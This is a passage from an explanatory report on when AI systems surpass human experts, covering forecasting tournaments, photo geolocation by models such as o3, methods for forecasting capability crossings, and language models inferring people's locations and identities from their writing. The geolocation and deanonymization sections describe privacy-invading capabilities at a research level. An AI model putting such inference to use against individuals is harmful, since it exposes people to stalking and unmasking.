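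However, the earlier trend was too unclear for this to count as a robust jump. Each season had only about a hundred questions, and the Q2 2025 score could have been anywhere from −28.6 to −11.4. Metaculus points out that the true score might have been −15 in all four seasons. The series also has no score for the second half of 2025, so it doesn't show whether the bots improved steadily through those months or all at once when better models came out.

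Here again, whether the bots have reached the human level depends on which bots are included and how performance is measured. The bot team consisted of the ten best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, they scored −12.1, about the same as the top ten in 2024. In spring 2026 the professionals were clearly ahead by questions won, doing better on 64 per cent of the 99 questions, a share that chance would rarely produce. They were roughly level with the bots by average score because the bots' wins were often larger.

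Another test is consistent with the average scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The best individuals may still have an edge. Four of the ten professionals in Metaculus's summer tournament beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

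## Why was expert-level photo location noticed late?

By February 2025, researchers had published evidence that general models located Street View scenes far better than ordinary people, and perhaps almost as well as strong GeoGuessr players. The ability became widely known only in April, when ChatGPT users began testing OpenAI's new model o3 on their own photos.

### What users found in April 2025

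OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in mid-April 2025. Both could crop, rotate and enlarge a picture while analysing it. On 17 April, the technology site BGR (2025) reported a viral trend of asking ChatGPT where a photograph was taken.

Piper's beach photograph stood out because it seemed to contain so little evidence. o3's explanation mentioned tan sand, medium surf, a sparse dune, a kite and a grey winter sky, all weak cues. Some commenters suspected that o3 had got the location from the image file's metadata, or from information it already had about where Piper lived.

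To rule this out, Alexander took screenshots of five pictures, flipped them left to right and saved them as new files. The first came from Street View, and the others were old private photographs that had never been online. Astral Codex Ten gives o3's answers:

| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, empty plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right plain, at a point about 180 km away |
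| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of a brown river | Mekong, northern Thailand | Ganges, near Varanasi |

Two of the five guesses were very good, and some of the wrong answers were partly right. o3 dated the photo of the student's room to between 2000 and 2007, and Alexander had taken it in about 2005. For another picture, it gave the correct answer, the Mekong, a 10 per cent chance, and made it the first choice when Alexander added that the picture was from 2008. But o3 guessed Minnesota for a sixth picture, which showed Alexander's old house in Michigan, although a whole house offers far more cues than an empty plain.

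Patterson's match compared o3 directly with a skilled player. Over five rounds, o3 scored 23,179 points and Patterson scored 22,054. A guess that is 380 km off loses about 1,125 points, which was the gap between them, so a single round could have reversed the result. By Willison's count, o3 was closer in only two rounds but gained more points on Patterson in those than it lost to him in the other three.

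Patterson also put false GPS coordinates into the image files. One set pointed to a suburb of Bangkok, but o3 classified the scene as resembling coffee country in the Andes and did not use the coordinates. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson's conclusion, from about 20 rounds, that o3 was at least as good as a Master player. But o3 was slower, often taking more than four minutes when Patterson usually needed less than two.

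### Failed tests and web searches

Other people got much worse results. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* describes a reader who gave o3 ten photographs with the metadata removed, using Alexander's long prompt. Four guesses were within about 3 km, three were between 230 and 760 km off, and three were at least 3,800 km off. The median error was about 255 km. Someone who tried only one of these photographs could have thought o3 uncanny if it was the one of Jerusalem, or useless if it was the one of central Illinois, which o3 placed in Japan.

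The reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations. This fits its failures elsewhere, such as a mountain scene in Kyrgyzstan that it placed in Colorado and streets in Siberia that it often placed thousands of kilometres away. In larger tests, accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of picture. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a benchmark of ten models, found that success depends mainly on urban settings, street-level views and recognisable landmarks. Qian and colleagues found that o3 placed 55 per cent of images from YouTube within 1 km, but only 2 per cent of those from Bilibili, a Chinese video site.

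The picture from Nepal may also have been easier to place than it looked. One reader pointed out that a person who plants a flag among high, bare rocks is quite likely to be near Mount Everest, so o3 could have made a fair inference from that weak cue without recognising the rocks. When Alexander then tried other mountains, o3 recognised the slopes of Mount Fuji but placed a photograph of Mount Olympus in France.

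The main objection to Patterson's match was that o3 had searched the web in two of the five rounds, which GeoGuessr's rules forbid. In the Austrian round, it read a taxi company's web address on a car window and looked up the company's town. Patterson repeated both rounds without search, and the guesses were nearly identical. Alexander objected that about half of the pictures contained legible place names. When a test is that easy, both players score near the maximum and small differences in where they click can decide the winner.

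### What researchers had already measured

In February 2025, two months before o3's release, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) published *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*. They collected 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries, each taken within 10 km of a city and facing a random direction. The models had to give coordinates for each image from that image alone. The human baseline came from eight volunteers, including the researchers, who had little or no experience of GeoGuessr.

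| Model or group | Median error | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 183 km | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 216 km | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 287 km | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 381 km | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 382 km | 71% |
| Eight volunteers | 3,624 km | – |

A second table in the paper gives the volunteers' median as 3,737 km, but either figure is about 20 times o1's.

Jay and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on a subset of 319 locations, letting it turn the camera in a new direction after each guess and guess again. Its median error fell from 226 km with one view to 151 km with three and 140 km with five. Champion players had a median error of 151 km in Haas and colleagues' duels, so Jay and colleagues concluded that a general model with simple tools could surpass experts.

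The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the players had located different and probably harder scenes, whereas all of Jay and colleagues' images came from near cities. GPT-4o had probably not passed Champion players, but it was clearly far above beginners and may have been close to Master level.

In the same month, *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best of four models named the right city for 53.8 per cent of images. Jay and colleagues note that earlier studies of general models had checked only whether the models named the right country. For a photo taken in Brazil, such a test scores a guess in the right town the same as one at the other end of the country, so it would have missed much of what separates experts from good amateurs.

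OpenAI had tested for the ability even earlier. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on its first widely available model that could read images, says the model generally did not go "deeper than the level of identifying a city". OpenAI took this as reassurance that the model alone was unlikely to reveal someone's precise location.

A GeoGuessr player would have read the same sentence differently, because a guess 25 km off, roughly the right city, earns about 4,917 points, more than the World Cup finalists' average. A model that usually named the right city would already have been extraordinarily good, but the report gives no figure for how often this one did. Alan Ritter, who worked on GeoRC, told Georgia Tech that OpenAI had played down the ability and that his team found such models to be among the best at locating images.

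### Was o3 a jump in ability or in attention?

One comparison, in *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), suggests a large jump in accuracy between two OpenAI models. On several thousand images, the median error was 88.4 km for GPT-4o and 8.2 km for o3. The mean error also fell, from 684 to 288 km, so the improvement was not confined to a few photographs near the middle of the distribution. However, the accuracy figures count only answers that the researchers could interpret, which may favour a model that fails to answer hard cases.

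Other rankings put o3 much closer to older models. On DeepGuessr, an online benchmark that Alexander cites, o1, which had been available since December 2024, came first. Gemini and o3 were close behind, and GPT-4o was almost as good. o3 was probably an improvement over GPT-4o, but these results make it unlikely that expert-level ability first appeared in April 2025.

The computer scientist Daniel Kang suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr, since the answers are easy to check. If so, the episode would be less surprising, because specialist systems such as PIGEON had beaten strong players in 2023. Alexander replied that GPT-4o, which presumably had less training of this kind, did almost as well on DeepGuessr. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether o3 had this special training, but it could not explain the results of older models.

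Public attention to AI photo location changed much more clearly than the ability itself did. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a study of photographs from Korea, dates widespread media interest to April 2025. Before then, most evidence about photo location was in research papers. Haas and colleagues had kept PIGEON's weights private to prevent misuse, so the public could not try it. By contrast, anyone who paid for ChatGPT could give o3 a holiday photograph, watch it examine the details and know at once whether the answer was right.

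Even the professionals at Bellingcat had apparently gone more than a year without testing models at photo location. That April, its founder, Eliot Higgins, wrote that models had "improved dramatically since we last tested them in 2023" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### How prompts and settings hide an ability

A model that can locate a photograph may not do so unless the user asks in the right way. One user gave o3 five landscape photographs with only the unfinished sentence "This picture was taken". In three of the five conversations, o3 tried to work out where. A second user got the same result with the same pictures and words. When the message was "Here is a picture" instead, o3 did not guess any of the locations.

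The first user then ran o4-mini 175 times, five times for each combination of seven vague prompts and five photographs. "This picture was taken" again produced the most guesses about location, and "Here is a picture" tied for the fewest. In one of the earlier conversations, about a storm over a suburb, o3's reasoning included Santa Clarita, California, as a possible location, but its answer left this out because the user had not asked. Someone who read only the answers could therefore have underestimated what the model had inferred.

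Piper's long prompt may also have improved the guesses themselves. It told o3 to record what it saw before interpreting it, list every region where a feature occurs, and choose five candidates before settling on one. It also warned that o3's first guesses were "sticky". These instructions encourage a model to compare how likely each cue is in several places, as the odds rule requires. Piper said the prompt helped a lot, but Alexander did not report running the same pictures without it.

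The effect of letting models look around is better documented. *Learning to Wander* (2026) describes a method that lets models choose new views before they answer. The method cut o3's error by 138.5 km and a weaker open model's by more than 1,000 km. Looking around doesn't always help, since some models in the Berkeley championship test ran out of steps before answering.

Bellingcat's 2025 trials show how much the product around a model can matter. In June, it tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photographs and compared the results with those of Google Lens, an image-search tool. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Lens and the rest did worse. The best was o4-mini-high, a version of o4-mini that reasons for longer.

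Two months later, Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of the photographs, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the newly released GPT-5, even in its slower Thinking mode, did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. For one city scene, o4-mini-high had identified the street, while GPT-5 Thinking named the wrong country. For a Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes, most older models had named the wrong Dutch town, but GPT-5 Thinking named France.

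Other tests don't support reading this result as a loss of ability. When Qian and colleagues set both models to reason at length and let them search, GPT-5 placed 64 per cent of the YouTube images within 1 km and o3 placed 55 per cent. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on location in all three settings of *ERGeoBench* (2026), a benchmark that also lets models look around, though o1 did slightly better than GPT-5 on single images. The most likely explanation is that the consumer version of GPT-5 did less processing on each picture than the versions researchers used. With only 20 photographs, chance may have contributed too.

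Google's AI Mode, a search product, won in August and was the only system to identify the Dutch beach correctly. It ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 but did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deep Research mode, so much of its advantage seems to have come from the tools and settings around the model. OpenAI had removed o4-mini-high from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, so for a time the public could not use the best OpenAI model in Bellingcat's tests.

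### When an ability exists, when someone measures it and when people know

A forecaster who asks when AI became good at locating photographs could mean any of three dates. For GPT-4o, they were months apart:

| Date | GPT-4o and photo location |
|---|---|
| The ability exists | by August 2024, the date of the version that Jay and colleagues tested |
| Someone measures it | February 2025, when they published their results |
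| It is widely known | April 2025, when o3 made chatbots' skill at the task famous |

Publication therefore came at least six months after the ability, and wide awareness two months after that. The ability may be older still, because an earlier version might have done as well. Better elicitation could also reveal an earlier date. If someone found a prompt that made a 2023 model as accurate as GPT-4o, the ability would have existed in 2023, even though nobody had used it.

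Mixing up the dates can make gradual progress look abrupt. Someone who followed only the news would have seen nothing between OpenAI's cautious report in September 2023 and Piper's beach photo in April 2025. Dating each result by the model's release would add several points to the trend, including GPT-4o in August 2024 and o1 in December. Researchers can fill in such a trend by running older models on a new test, but only while companies still make those models available.

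The right date to forecast also depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast of when misuse would become possible should have aimed at August 2024, before the published measurements or the headlines, because a stalker could in principle have used GPT-4o then to work out where a victim's photographs were taken. A forecast of when the public would become concerned should have aimed at April 2025, eight months later.

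## Can such crossings be forecast in advance?

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's test score to within 5 or 10 percentage points, but they have a much worse record of predicting the year AI will pass experts. Forecasters have four main methods: extrapolating from past scores, from a model's general ability, or from small or partly trained models, and asking experts.

### Extending the trend

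The simplest method is to plot the best score at each date, draw a line through the points and see when it reaches the human level. This requires several scores and a measured human level, all on the same test.

A straight line through raw scores eventually gives impossible results, such as a location error below 0 km or an accuracy above 100 per cent. Forecasters avoid this by changing the scale. For distance errors they plot the logarithm, which assumes that the error shrinks by the same proportion each year. For accuracy they plot the log odds of a right answer, called the *logit*:

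logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of right answers. On this scale, going from 50 to 73 per cent is as big a step as going from 73 to 88. If the best system is now at p and its logit rises by b a year, it will reach a human level h in

t = (logit(h) − logit(p)) / b

years.

ImageNet shows how much the forecast depends on the scale and, even more, on the data. The best program's error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010, about 25.8 in 2011 and 15.3 in 2012, when AlexNet entered. The table shows when a line through the first and last scores would have reached the trained annotator's error rate of 5.1 per cent. A network passed that level in 2015.

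| Scores used | Raw error | Log of error | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 2020 | 2029 | 2026 |
| 2010–2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2015 |

A forecaster extrapolating the trend in 2011 could not have foreseen AlexNet and would have predicted the crossing 5 to 14 years too late. A year later, with AlexNet included in the trend, the forecast would have been right to within about a year on any scale. The forecaster in 2011 would also have had to guess the human level, because nobody had measured it yet.

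### Working from general ability

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 tests rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. A model's scores on other tests are therefore some guide to its score on a test it hasn't taken.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, turned this into a forecasting method. They collected the scores of 77 language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, then condensed each model's scores into three numbers. The first number, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the differences between models, and the three together for about 97 per cent. The researchers then fitted the formula

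logit(E) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where E is the error rate on the task they want to predict, the S's are the model's three numbers, and the other terms are weights learned from models that have already tried the task.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by learning the weights from weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. It worked even on tasks where the ability had seemed to appear suddenly and most of the weaker models scored barely better than chance. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them against 20 newer models four months later.

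The formula needs the new model's scores on other tests, so it can't give a date by itself. A forecaster must also predict how fast general ability will rise. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and tests on one scale, helps with this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that

logit(score) = a · (C − D)

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when C equals D. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models, they found that the capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 0.67. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about one year's rise.

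Adding general ability as a middle step improves forecasts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted newer models' scores on six text benchmarks using only older models. For the best models, predicting scores directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting general ability from the release date, and then the score from general ability, reduced the error to 8.2 points. With training compute instead of the release date, the error was 11.9 points for direct forecasts and 10.5 points with the middle step.

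The method predicts poorly for some tasks, including working out where a photo was taken. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better on GeoBench than their general capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse. The method seems to have the same problem with reading medical scans. Ho and colleagues give o3 and xAI's Grok 4 the same capability score, 2.51, but on Radiology's Last Exam o3 scored 23 per cent and Grok 4 scored 12. The test has only 50 cases, so some of that gap may be chance.

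The method also tends to predict crossings on new tests too late. Ho and colleagues think their formula probably overestimates a test's difficulty when few models have done well on it. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index even if it is very capable in its field, so an index of this kind would not have predicted PIGEON.

### Working from small or partly trained models

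AI developers can predict a large model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, before they train it. They train several small models, see how the loss falls as computing power grows, and extend that curve to the size they plan to build. The loss follows such curves closely. Task scores are harder to predict because the developer must also convert the predicted loss into a score.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual conversion assumes the average loss is enough to predict performance on every task. This is doubtful for tasks with many weak cues. Knowing which countries have bollards with black caps hardly affects how well a model predicts ordinary text, but it can decide a round of GeoGuessr.

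Another difficulty is that small models may score no better than chance, which leaves no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got round this by giving weak models extra training on the task itself, known as *fine-tuning*. The more examples a model trained on, the weaker it could be and still show the ability. The researchers measured how this threshold moved and fitted the curve

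E = k · (log N)^r + c

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, N is the number of training examples, and k, r and c are constants. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gave the point at which a model should have the ability without fine-tuning.

In some cases, researchers have correctly predicted an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the models they based the prediction on. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, predicting across a fourfold increase gives about 18 months of warning.

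PIGEON, made by fine-tuning the general model CLIP, passed Champion players about three years before general models very likely did. The delay has been longer in medicine. Ten years after a specialist program matched ophthalmologists at detecting one eye disease, general models still hadn't clearly passed radiologists on hard scans. A specialist's success proves that the images contain enough cues, but it doesn't reliably predict when a general model will be able to use them.

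Outsiders can rarely use these methods on the leading models, because companies keep the loss figures and partly trained versions private. The forecasts also don't account for changes a company makes to a model after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can substantially change the model's task scores.

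### How large are the errors now?

The most accurate recent results come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Like Snell and colleagues, they tried to learn from models that score near zero, but they gave the models hints instead of extra training. A hint might be the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. With enough help, even a weak model gets some answers right, and its accuracy rises smoothly as it gets more help. The researchers fitted a single curve relating accuracy to model size and amount of help, then used it to predict how a larger model would score with no help.

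In one test, researchers used small models to predict how well a model trained with at least 1,000 times as much computing power would do on school mathematics problems. The larger model got 25.9 per cent right. The researchers' forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while the usual method's forecast was 13 points too low.

| Forecast by | Information used | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
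| Pimpale and colleagues | Release date | 12.5 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Release date and general ability | 8.2 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Model size | 21 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Model size and hints | 4.3 points |

The two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable. The first pair are root-mean-square errors, which weight large misses heavily, and the second pair are medians. Van Adrichem and colleagues also chose difficult tests on which small models score near zero, where the usual method performs worst.

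Photo location largely avoids that problem because its scoring gives partial credit, which diagnosis scoring does less. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1 per cent on Radiology's Last Exam, which gives little indication of how close it was to doing better. Hints might help there, such as a radiologist's notes with the diagnosis removed. For photo location, the explanations that Casapu and the other players wrote could serve the same purpose.

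A forecast also depends on the test's mix of questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which studied models trained with 48 different budgets, warns that overall accuracy combines separate trends on individual questions. A forecast for one set of scans may therefore not hold for another.

The error in the date depends on how fast scores are rising. An 8-point error moves the crossing by about five months if the best score rises by 20 points a year, but by two years if it rises by 4 points a year.

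### What experts predicted

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, so hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to The Decoder, other researchers such as Richard Sutton agreed, but Hinton later had to retract the prediction because he had treated radiology as if it consisted only of analysing images.

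Hinton's forecast about the images themselves is harder to judge, because he didn't name a test or a group of radiologists. On hard cases from across radiology, the best general model was 53 points behind radiologists in September 2025, four years after the earlier of his two dates. In mid-2026, with the ten years almost over, radiologists were still narrowly ahead.

Survey questions are more precise. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 about when AI would reach 32 milestones. Levermore (2023) later judged which milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023. Four of the milestones involve perception. The table shows when the researchers expected an even chance of success. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for a year and others for a probability by a given year, then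 combined the answers. Levermore used only the first group's answers.

| Milestone | Combined answers | Asked for a year | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object | – | late 2020 | yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | spring 2024 | mid-2026 | yes |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | late 2025 | mid-2024 | no |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | early 2028 | mid-2026 | yes |

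AI transcribed speech at least a year earlier than the combined answers predicted, and produced the video about five years earlier. The video result is less certain, because Levermore's short label describes making a video from a photograph, which is a different task. Changing the wording of the question also shifted the expected dates by more than a year.

Levermore estimates that the researchers expected about 9 of the 32 milestones to have happened, and 10 had. Their *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.21, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Giving every milestone the same 28 per cent chance, or 9 in 32, would have scored 0.22. The researchers were about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but hardly better than this flat guess at predicting which ones. Levermore rounded their probabilities down,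 which makes their forecasts look somewhat worse than they were.

None of the 32 questions was about reading scans, matching faces or working out where photographs were taken, so the survey gives no direct forecast for the tasks where the crossings are best documented.

Later surveys gave earlier dates for many milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected several near-term milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016. In the October 2023 round, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. Because the forecast changed that much in little more than a year, its exact date is not very informative.

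Recent forecasts of AI benchmark scores have had mixed success. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three text benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was roughly right on benchmarks, though those forecasters had to look only a year ahead.

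Over longer periods, forecasts depend heavily on who makes them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts made in 2026 of when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### A back-test on hard scans

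A back-test makes a forecast using only the data available at an earlier date, then compares it with what happened. Radiology's Last Exam allows a small one. In September 2025, Datta and colleagues reported a best score of 30 per cent, by GPT-5. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 per cent on the same 50 cases, a rise of 21 points in two months. Radiologists had scored 83 per cent, 32 points higher still, so a straight line through the two AI scores reaches their level about three months later, in February 2026.

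Other reasonable choices give other dates. GPT-5 was tested on 12 August, not in September, so the rise took 100 days. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 57 per cent when Datta and colleagues ran it through the API. A forecaster could also use the logit scale, since the straight line through the test dates would pass 100 per cent in July 2026.

Extrapolating from general ability gives the latest date. Ho and colleagues put o3's capability at 2.51 and GPT-5's at 2.65, and the two models scored 23 and 30 per cent on the exam. These figures imply that the slope in their formula, a, is about 2.6. Going from 51 to 83 per cent would take another 0.6 units of capability, or about 13 months at the usual pace.

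| Scores used | Method | Forecast date for 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in September, 51% in November | straight line | February 2026 |
| 30% on 12 August, 57% on 20 November | straight line | February 2026 |
| 30% on 12 August, 51% on 20 November | straight line | April 2026 |
| 30% on 12 August, 51% on 20 November | logit | May 2026 |
| 51% on 20 November | general ability | December 2026 |

In mid-2026, radiologists were still slightly ahead on accuracy in the second, harder version of the exam, and further ahead when the scoring penalized confident mistakes. The February forecast therefore looks too early. This is a reason not to trust such trend lines too much, but it isn't clean evidence that the forecast was wrong.

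One reason is that the line rests on only two points, which can't show whether progress was steady. Each score also comes from only 50 cases, so GPT-5's true score could have been anywhere from 20 to 42 per cent. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true rise could have been anything from about 2 to 40 points, which puts the crossing between early 2026 and 2030. Both models read the same cases, which should narrow that range somewhat. A forecaster in September 2025 would have made the opposite mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released some months before GPT-5, had already scored 29 per cent, so the best score hardly seemed to be moving.

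The other reason is that the test changed. Gemini 3 Pro was at least 26 points behind radiologists on the first version but nearly level with them on the second. Better AI can't explain most of that change, because the model was the same. The second version had new cases, and readers could answer "I don't know", which lowers the accuracy of a careful radiologist who declines to guess. To check the February forecast properly, someone would have to test the early 2026 models on the original 50 cases.

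On another test, models may already have caught up with experts, leaving nothing to forecast. Morton, in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*, reports a study in which the best model was on a par with expert radiologists on the Radiological Society of North America's quiz questions. The study came out on 12 August 2025, the same day that GPT-5 scored 30 per cent on Radiology's Last Exam.

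### What a usable forecast should state

Hinton gave dates but did not say how to test his forecast. A usable forecast specifies the measure, such as raw accuracy on a fixed set of cases, and the human score to compare against, including whether it is a group's average or its best member's score.

The forecast should also specify how the AI's abilities are elicited, since this can matter as much as a year or more of progress. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 AI agents would fix 54 per cent of a set of real software bugs with a simple set-up and 87 per cent with the best one. When they wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 per cent with their simple tools and 62 per cent with the best public ones.

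Finally, a forecast should give a range of dates with probabilities, so that others can score it later. In November 2025, a careful forecaster might have written:

A general model will score at least 83 per cent, the average of the four radiologists, on the original 50 cases of Radiology's Last Exam. The score will be the average of three runs through the programming interface, at the highest reasoning setting and without web search. The chance that such a model is publicly available is 10 per cent by February 2026, 50 per cent by December 2026 and 90 per cent by 2030.

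The first date comes from the fastest line in the back-test, the second from general ability and the third from the slowest rise that the small sample allows. The probabilities are judgements that another forecaster might make differently. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train would care most about the later two dates, while someone guarding against a dangerous ability should prepare for the earliest.

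## How well do models infer who people are and where they live?

By late 2026, the best models could often name the author of an unsigned text. They could also estimate where people lived from a week of tweets, coming within about 20 km of home for half of a group of American users. Nobody has given professional investigators the same tasks, so these results can't show whether models do better than investigators.

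### People as the answer

In a test reported in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 concluded from an online complaint about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a hook turn that the writer probably lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre. Most cues in ordinary writing are weaker. Dialect, slang, a favourite team, trade jargon and a habit of never using capital letters each fit many people, but they fit some much better than others.

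The odds rule shows why a modest number of such cues can single out one person. If each cue were as strong as those in the earlier example with 100 countries, about 13 would give even odds of identifying one person among a million, and about 18 would do so among everyone in the United States. Real cues overlap, so the true numbers are higher, but some cues are also much stronger. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans.

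Anthropic argues that cost has protected people from intelligence agencies more than secrecy has, because much of the data is free or cheap but analysts' time is expensive. Lermen and colleagues make the same argument about people who post under pseudonyms. A skilled investigator could identify many of them, but would spend the hours only on an important target. A model could therefore do a lot of harm if it is nearly as good as an investigator and much cheaper.

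### Personal facts from Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled each user by hand for facts such as age, sex, income and place of residence. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5 per cent of the labels the researchers were reasonably sure of, and its first three guesses included the matching label 95.2 per cent of the time. It did best on sex, at 98 per cent, and worst on income, at 63 per cent.

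Two people spent a total of 112 hours labelling the 520 profiles, work worth about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, so it could have processed about 58,000 profiles for $2,250. It ran eight requests at once. Running them one at a time would have taken up to 3.7 hours, which is still about 30 times faster than the people.

The paper describes this as close to expert human performance, but GPT-4 was scored against the researchers' own judgements, so the test has the same weakness as scans graded by a panel. The labellers could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from, while GPT-4 had only the comments.

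The best human figure for comparison comes from the quarter of the data that two people labelled independently. They agreed on 222 of 246 facts, or 90 per cent, and GPT-4 agreed with the labels almost as often. On those 222 facts, GPT-4's first guess matched their label 92.7 per cent of the time.

In a smaller test with independent answers, GPT-4 read 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people and identified the writer's sex correctly 90.2 per cent of the time. The best specialised program in a 2018 competition scored 82.2 per cent on similar data, so GPT-4 had probably overtaken the specialist programs. No people took that test either.

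GPT-4 still got about 55 per cent of locations right after a commercial tool had removed place names and other explicit details, compared with 86 per cent before. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that a later system built on GPT-4 inferred an average of 86 facts about each Reddit user, with accuracies of 85 per cent and above.

Ordinary people seem to be poor judges of what their writing reveals. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed short texts to 240 Americans and asked which of eight facts a model could infer from each. The participants did only a little better than chance, and when they rewrote a text to hide the fact, they succeeded 28 per cent of the time. The study didn't ask them to guess the writer's age or city themselves, so it doesn't measure human skill at the inference.

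### Linking accounts to people

Lermen and colleagues measured how often language models can identify a person by name, rather than only infer details such as their city and job. They used people who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum, so that they could check the models' answers. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether models could match the accounts again. They also split Reddit users' histories in two and tested whether models could match the halves.

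Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all true matches that it finds. A system that answers only when its confidence is high has higher precision but lower recall. The table shows recall at 99 per cent precision. The older method is adapted from one that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Accounts to match | Candidates | Language models | Older method |
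|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Hacker News | 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit user, a year apart | 10,000 | about 33% | about 0% |
| One Reddit user, in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The film forums were hard because the models had only people's opinions of films to work from. More cues helped a lot. At 90 per cent precision, the models found 3 per cent of users who had discussed just one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more.

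A larger pool of candidates gave people little extra protection. As the number of Hacker News candidates grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90 per cent precision fell only from 68 to 55 per cent. The odds rule predicts this slow decline, since about four more cues, each with a ratio of 3, can offset an 89-fold increase in candidates.

These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. People who link their own accounts aren't trying to hide, and two halves of one account are more alike than a person's public and secret accounts would be. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the rate of wrong answers should carry over to real cases.

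That rate also depends on how many of the people searched for are among the candidates. Suppose a system finds 45 per cent of those who are, and wrongly names someone for 0.5 per cent of those who are not. If only one person in 100 is among the candidates, slightly more than half of the system's answers will be wrong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one in 10,000 were among them, a stricter threshold could keep 90 per cent of answers correct and still find 9 per cent of the people who are there. That would require the system to name someone wrongly for only about one in a million people who are not among the candidates. The test included just 5,000 such people, far too few to establish so low a rate.

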